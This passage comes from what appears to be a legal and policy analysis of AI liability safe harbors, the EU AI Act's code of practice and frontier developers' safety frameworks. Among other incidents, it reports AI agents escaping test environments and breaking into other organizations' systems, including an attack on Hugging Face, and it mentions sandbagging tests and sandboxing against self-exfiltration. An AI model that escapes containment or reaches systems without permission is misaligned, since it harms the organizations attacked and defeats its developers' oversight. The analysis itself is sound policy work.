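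A harmonised standard would give stronger protection. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity applies only to the duties the standard covers, and only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A cybersecurity standard would create no presumption about testing for biological weapons, just as a crash test didn't help Kia in a case about an airbag that failed to inflate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also first judge the standard suitable, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

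All of this concerns regulatory duties. The Commission can fine a developer, but victims get none of the money and have to sue under other laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines on these models apply only to the AI Act. Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers immunity from damages for agreeing to the EU's requirements, but agreeing to them doesn't give developers that immunity in Europe. The Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier for victims of AI to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

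### Who wrote the code

The act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up a code, with support from civil society and academics. The Office instead had independent experts write the text. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the groups responsible for the safety chapter. Their six vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the tort law paper that the example of the escaped worm comes from.

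More than 1,000 people and organizations took part in the consultation. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025 (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025)), two months after the act's deadline. Every participant could answer surveys and join working groups, but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also mentions workshops for developers. Developers therefore had more access than other participants, though they didn't control the text as they would if the benchmark were industry practice.

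The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

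A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another way of meeting them. It therefore gains little by refusing unless it expects its own method to be cheaper or the Commission to be lenient.

The act also gave the industry a reason not to push for too weak a code. Under *Article 56*, the Commission may write binding rules of its own if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. American safe harbor clauses rarely contain such a threat. The original act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power in July 2026, so the code is likely to remain voluntary.

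### What changed between drafts

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The substance changed less than the count did because the experts merged several commitments.

Under Article 56, the AI Office should aim for the code to include performance indicators where appropriate. The second draft had them, but the third dropped them, and the final code has stronger reporting commitments instead. Without indicators, developers have more freedom to choose their methods, but the AI Office has no agreed figure to cite when a developer falls short.

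The March draft called for state-of-the-art security that reached at least the third of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The final text lets each developer set its own security goal, but the goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a government. It defines these as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for attacks, which is close to RAND's description of the attackers its third level should stop. The level of protection hardly changed, although the final text asks for "appropriate" measures instead of state-of-the-art ones.

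The March draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities. In the final code, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so a developer could leave it out and still claim to follow the code. EU whistleblower law protects workers separately, which limits the effect of this change on them.

All three changes gave developers more freedom, as many companies wanted. Company lobbying did not necessarily cause them, because governments, academics and campaigners were also commenting on the drafts. The final code kept the expensive requirement for outside experts to test a model before release, with two exceptions.

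### The state of the art

The code's glossary distinguishes two benchmarks that American bills tend not to separate. A "best practice" is a method that developers of these models accept as the best available at a given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice". A developer can therefore follow best practice and still fall short of the state of the art if a better method exists that the industry hasn't adopted.

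This is close to Hand's view in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry can lag, but the code writes that view into the rule, so nobody has to persuade a judge of it. The code's benchmark also rises without a new edition, while Ohio's changes only when a publisher revises its framework.

The code requires the state of the art mostly for measuring risk. Signatories promise to use at least state-of-the-art methods for testing models, working out how a risk could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. Their tests must also draw out a model's full abilities and account for the possibility that it is deliberately underperforming. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", which under the glossary's definition can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. In a recital, however, signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often require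 at least the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office could cite that recital against a developer whose safeguards fall short of the state of the art, but it would have an easier case against one whose tests do.

The code also lets developers choose how much risk to accept. For each of four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation), a signatory must define measurable levels of danger, set a limit, and explain why that limit is acceptable. It must include a safety margin and may proceed only if the risk falls within the limit.

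The two developers that tolerated working malware in 1% and 20% of attempts could both have followed NIST's framework. Under the code, the developer with the 20% limit would have to justify it in a report to the AI Office, normally without redactions, and the Office could reject the justification. The code sets no limit of its own, so the result depends on how closely the Office reads these reports and how willing it is to overrule a developer.

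Two other provisions encourage improvement. Under one recital, a developer that can show equal or better safety by more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art. Jane, the doctor with the safer but unusual method, lacked this kind of protection. The other provision requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner after certain events, including a serious incident or near miss involving a *similar* model that suggests the signatory's own risks are unacceptable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other signatories with comparable models had reason to check their own safeguards. New York's law doesn't require competitors to respond to such incidents.

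A standard tied to the state of the art can put the company that advances it at a disadvantage. If developer E invents a better test and publishes it, the state of the art rises and E's rivals may have to match it. E may welcome that if its rivals find the test expensive. But if E expects its own future models to do badly on the test, it has a reason not to publish it. The code doesn't prevent E from keeping the method confidential, although E must describe its evaluations to the AI Office.

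### Models similar to ones already judged safe

The code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The comparison starts from a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or its developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
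3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Second, its scores on state-of-the-art benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new design, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. Where the information is uncertain, the developer must leave a wide safety margin.

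The developer of a qualifying model doesn't need to have outside experts test it before release or give outsiders free access to study it afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model.

The first condition accepts models from before July 2025 as safe references even if nobody assessed them under the code, which looks like lock-in. It matters less every month, because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those models and can't qualify by comparison with them.

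Gradual drift is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer releases a model that outsiders have tested, then ten more, each scoring 2% higher than the one before. If the developer compares each model with its immediate predecessor, every step may look minor, but the last model scores about 22% higher than the first (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), and outsiders need not have tested any of the ten. The AI Office would receive a report on each model and could object, but the code doesn't require a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested. A simple amendment could add that requirement.

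If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the full duties. A developer that releases a model every few months might replace the affected model before the deadline.

The security commitment has a different exemption, for any model less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But it also means that if one company publishes a powerful model, its rivals no longer have a duty under the commitment to protect their weaker ones.

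### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office worked mainly through technical discussions with developers. It still prefers this approach, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2, 2026, it can also demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual revenue, and restrict or recall a model. The procedural rules for tests and fines took effect on August 10 (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

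New York's first penalty was too small to stop developer E from skipping promised testing to save $60 million. If E has $20 billion in revenue, the Commission could fine it $600 million, so skipping the tests would lose E money on average if the chance of the maximum fine were above 10%. The comparison is rough because the Commission would have to find a breach of the act, not just of the code, and may well impose less than the maximum.

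The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

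In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had voluntarily provided insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews story. No Commission fines had been reported by early December.

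Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model during a test, a developer could argue that the Commission had no power over them. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to manage risks arising from "the development" of their models, a requirement that would mean little if every test before release were exempt.

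The code is clearer than the act about models still in development, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life. One measure it lists is isolating models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out. But the code is voluntary, so if the act doesn't cover a model in testing, the Commission can't fine a signatory for breaking that promise.

### The missing standards

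The harmonised standards that would replace the code don't exist yet. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have spent several years on standards for the AI Act, but these cover "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), not general-purpose models.

Even the standards from CEN and CENELEC are late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish them by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete the six most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They adopted one on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The European Commission has to review each finished standard before following it can create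 a presumption of conformity. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has put off requesting standards for general-purpose models while it tests the code. The delay may be good for safety. A standard would give developers a presumption of conformity, which is stronger protection than the code gives, but standards take years to write and revise. Companies also have a large role in writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted in early 2025 that more than half the members of the committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. A standard that copied the code's phrase "state of the art" would stay current longer than one that listed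 particular tests, but it would give developers less of the certainty they want.

### The Product Liability Directive

People injured by an AI system in Europe can sue under a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, including AI, put on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Following the code of practice is no defense. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can make a court presume a defect if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a claimant might use a breach of Article 55 against a developer.

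Under the directive, a maker has a defense against liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time after release while the maker still controls the product, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers can lose the defense if researchers find a flaw six months after launch.

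This benchmark is further from industry practice than anything in the code. The EU's Court of Justice explained the difference in 1997, in a case the Commission brought against the United Kingdom over how it had written an earlier version of the defense into British law. Under the British statute, the defense depended on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Court held that the test is the most advanced knowledge that exists, as long as the maker could have had access to it, rather than the practices and safety standards of the maker's industry. As an example of knowledge that might not be accessible, one of the Court's advisers had described a study that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. The British government still won, because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would read the statute differently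 from the Court.

Suppose that in January a university team publishes a cheap test that finds a dangerous ability the usual tests miss. One of five developers adopts it in March and the other four in September. The table shows when a developer could no longer safely rely on the old tests.

| Benchmark | Old tests stop being enough |
| --- | --- |
| Industry practice as an affirmative defense | September |
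| "Best practice" in the EU code | When developers accept the new test as the best, between March and September |
| Hand's rule | January, though negligence is easier to prove after March |
| "State of the art" in the EU code | January or soon after |
| Undiscoverable-defect defense | January, if developers could have read the study |

The defense also doesn't reward a developer for not looking for risks, as Ramakrishnan fears negligence law does, because the developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If a test that anyone could have run would have exposed the defect, a developer that never ran it can't use the defense.

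An English judge read the defense even more narrowly in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but couldn't tell which bags did. The judge held that once people knew of the problem, the supplier couldn't use the defense, even though it couldn't find the infected bags. Developers are in a similar position with jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because they know such prompts exist but can't find them all. Courts in the EU don't have to follow the English ruling, and they would first have to decide whether a model that someone can jailbreak is defective at all.

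Governments can also remove the defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the earlier directive, and the revised one lets countries keep such rules.

The directive is narrower than American negligence law in that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data they don't use solely for work. If the worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' example spread across Europe, someone who lost family photographs could claim under the directive. A factory that had to stop production, or a company in Hugging Face's position, would have to rely instead on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. A developer could then offer its record under the code as evidence that it had taken care.

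## What frontier developers' own safety practice consists of

A safe harbor clause that protects industry practice would make developers' practices the legal benchmark. In late 2026, those practices are easiest to find in the companies' frontier AI frameworks, but the frameworks change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into force between February and July 2026.

### Five frameworks

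The frameworks share a basic method. A company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model comes close to having one.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds. The first is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The second is a model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to design a new weapon. The third concerns models that companies rely on so heavily that the models could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth is met either by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or by a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due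 to AI doing the research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with "High" and "Critical" levels for each. The table compares these two documents with those that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. A court judging a release in late 2026 would have to use the version of each document that applied at the time.

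| Developer and version | What counts as too dangerous | Security of model weights | When it would stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, described in words | Keeps or improves its current controls; recommends about RAND's fourth level to the whole industry for the most dangerous models | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical levels in three areas | Set controls for High models | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
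| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | RAND's second to fourth level, as recommendations | May put release or development on hold |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | As far as feasible and commercially practicable | Stops development if it can't reduce a critical risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | Enough to stop motivated thieves who don't work for a government | May shut a system down temporarily |

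Only xAI set a simple numerical limit on how often its safeguards may fail, at 1 time in 20. This limit is easy to check but generous. If 10,000 people each asked for dangerous help once, a model that passes could answer up to 500 of them. The other four companies rely on judgments about what a model could do for an attacker, and two honest teams could judge the same model differently.

### Security and outside testing

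Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses. The company calls the industry recommendations its "north star" but writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

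A safe harbor clause based on industry practice would presumably count only the company's own plan, because nobody yet follows the company's recommendation. In an ordinary negligence case, the recommendation would help the injured person, because a developer that has published a better precaution and explained why it is needed can hardly say it hadn't thought of it.

Outside review is even less settled, and Anthropic describes its own version as an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It promises a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A trust that oversees the company can also request a full review. Reviewers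 must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend on it for their survival, and they should publish their criticisms within 30 days. In a separate yearly review, outsiders check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe.

OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. A court could not tell from either company's promise how many weeks of outside testing are customary.

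### Provisions that depend on rivals

Some of the promises in these frameworks also depend on what other developers do. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The revision also relaxed OpenAI's earlier commitment, reported by Fortune (2025), not to release any model above "medium" risk. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the document was not much of a commitment because OpenAI didn't state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

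Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version replaced that commitment with three narrower ones:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
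- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second promise holds only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so a single careless company can cancel it. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is about 66% (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). At 80% each, it is about 41%.

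Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances, as a later version makes explicit.

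I think the argument is good for some risks and poor for others. A criminal looking for help with a weapon will use the least protected model that is capable enough, so if a rival already sells one, stopping a better-protected model may prevent very little. But when a developer pauses, it prevents the accidents it would have caused itself, such as its agents escaping from a test and attacking another company, however careless its rivals are.

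Google DeepMind presents some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they are less effective if other developers don't adopt them. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer meets that test, so the threshold rises without any change to Meta's document.

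If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models already create the risk, its policy requires its report to compare its safeguards with theirs. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

### How the benchmark could fall in rounds

A safe harbor based on the median of industry practice somewhat discourages developers from cutting safeguards alone, because a developer that does so falls below the median and loses protection. Provisions in developers' safety policies that depend on what rivals do can weaken this restraint by allowing several developers to cut safeguards at the same time.

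Suppose developer A gives outside experts two weeks to test each new model, and developers B, C, D and E give them eight. A law gives an affirmative defense to any developer that matches the median, which is eight weeks. C and D have frameworks that let them adjust their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as they stay more careful than the rival. Each adjustment closes half the gap between their testing time and A's.

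| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Median weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A releases a dangerous model; C and D adjust | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| B and E follow | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A releases another; C and D adjust again | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B and E follow | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If D alone had cut to five weeks, the median would have stayed at eight and D would have lost its defense. Once C cuts too, the median is five and both are protected again. B and E can then save three weeks per release, worth $90 million at the earlier figure of $30 million a week, without giving up any protection. No one has broken a promise or made an agreement with a competitor. After another round the four would be at 2.75 weeks, and they would keep approaching A's two weeks.

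Under Hand's rule, B's and E's eight weeks would be good evidence against C and D in the second step, but the safe harbor makes that evidence irrelevant. A duty that doesn't depend on what rivals do, such as the EU's requirement to reduce systemic risks, would also interrupt the sequence.

The example may exaggerate the danger. C and D would have to lower their safeguards at about the same time, and either could face a lawsuit if a disaster happened while the median was still eight. A company that has to announce such a change may also decide against it because of the publicity. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is a weaker restraint, since it is easier to satisfy once a rival has released something dangerous. A legislature could prevent this sequence by allowing the benchmark to rise but not fall.

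Developers' safety practice has already weakened without any safe harbor. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the comparison, pledged to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within those limits. Less than two years later, Anthropic decided it could no longer make that promise unilaterally.

### Practices that spread

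The frameworks themselves are evidence in the other direction. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI had published drafts or final versions by February 2025. GovAI notes that the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. In about two years, a voluntary practice at one company became a legal duty for its competitors, without a safe harbor to encourage it.

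The safeguards themselves have spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with its stricter protections against biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI applied its own safeguards for High biological capability to a new agent, and in August Google added protections to a model that came near its threshold. The models' similar abilities probably explain much of the timing, but it was harder for OpenAI and Google to call such safeguards impractical after Anthropic had sold a product with them. Anthropic's promise to copy other developers' better safeguards when they cost about the same would make such imitation a policy, though a weak one.

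The best recent example of restraint is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to its safety chief, it did so because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

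OpenAI did this while competitors were selling strong models, which counts against the view that companies always match their least careful rival. But it was also facing lawsuits and an investigation by California's attorney general over the attack on Hugging Face, and had no safe harbor to protect it, so its decision doesn't show what it would have done if following industry practice had made it immune.

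### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI halted that release, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

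1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

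The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

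*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatory companies already had several of the measures in place, so the accord largely wrote down existing practice. Like NIST's framework, it describes a process and sets no level of risk, so xAI, with its limit of 1 in 20, and a company with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could both comply. But the accord's third and fourth layers call for more than some companies' frameworks did. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only in narrow circumstances, while the accord calls for an outside auditor as a regular part of the system.

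The accord could matter in ordinary negligence law even though it isn't binding. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through tort law. If a signatory never hired an auditor and its model then caused a disaster, a lawyer could show the jury that its leader had signed a statement that companies should have one. There was no such evidence against the landlords in *Trimarco v. Klein*, who had not signed anything about safety glass.

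In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices" for AI safety. If a law gave a defense to developers that follow industry best practice, the companies would be deciding at these meetings what developers, including themselves, had to do to be immune. The doctors' committee that chose Maine's guidelines was in a similar position, but it drew on national guidelines that others had written for other purposes.

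Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, responded to the accord by calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation. The accord itself allows that it may eventually make sense to put its steps into law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

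### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the two model liability bills, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers to grade eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and planning for existential risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D in planning for existential risks.

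The grades depend on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good safeguards would score badly. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and a panel chosen by the industry might have graded more generously. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. The median grade of C would be an unattractive ceiling for a legislature to set through a safe harbor, though it would give the companies graded D a reason to improve.

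In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, compared twelve companies' frameworks without grading them. Most of the frameworks described dangerous abilities, security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models and conditions for halting development or deployment, but they differed greatly in detail. A court could use such a comparison to identify which topics are customary, but not to decide what a company has to do about them.

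### Could a court identify the practice?

A court could easily find that the industry's practice is to publish a framework, test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and add safeguards when a model looks dangerous. It would have much more trouble finding a customary limit on risk, length of outside testing or point at which to stop, because the five companies' documents differ on all three. If a clause protected "industry practice", the court's easiest course would be to protect any developer that took the steps all five share, even if it took them badly.

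Companies now also keep more than one safety document. Anthropic uses separate compliance frameworks for laws such as California's SB 53, and its main policy remains voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the California and EU rules. The Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping separate documents is sensible, but the promises a state can enforce may be narrower than the ones a company makes elsewhere. If sued, a developer would present the legal document as its practice, while the injured person would present the more demanding one.

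Some of the relevant practice isn't public. In the summer of 2026 the government finished a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Under a practice-based clause, a small developer could be judged by a standard it had never seen, while large companies that had been briefed knew what to do.

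Custom also means what companies do, and their documents are only evidence of that. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and found that one round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal and published them itself, which few others have done. At OpenAI, executives pushed for faster testing and staff concerns about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarizes. An outsider reading only the frameworks would not have learned of the problems at either company. Kierans and colleagues write that such opacity makes it hard to verify companies' safety claims or to establish appropriate liability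 when harm occurs.

Test environments are the clearest example of what a court might find if it could see everything developers do. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluations and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Three of the five leading developers have therefore had the same kind of failure. A developer sued over a future escape could argue, under a clause that protects industry practice, that its containment was as good as most developers'.
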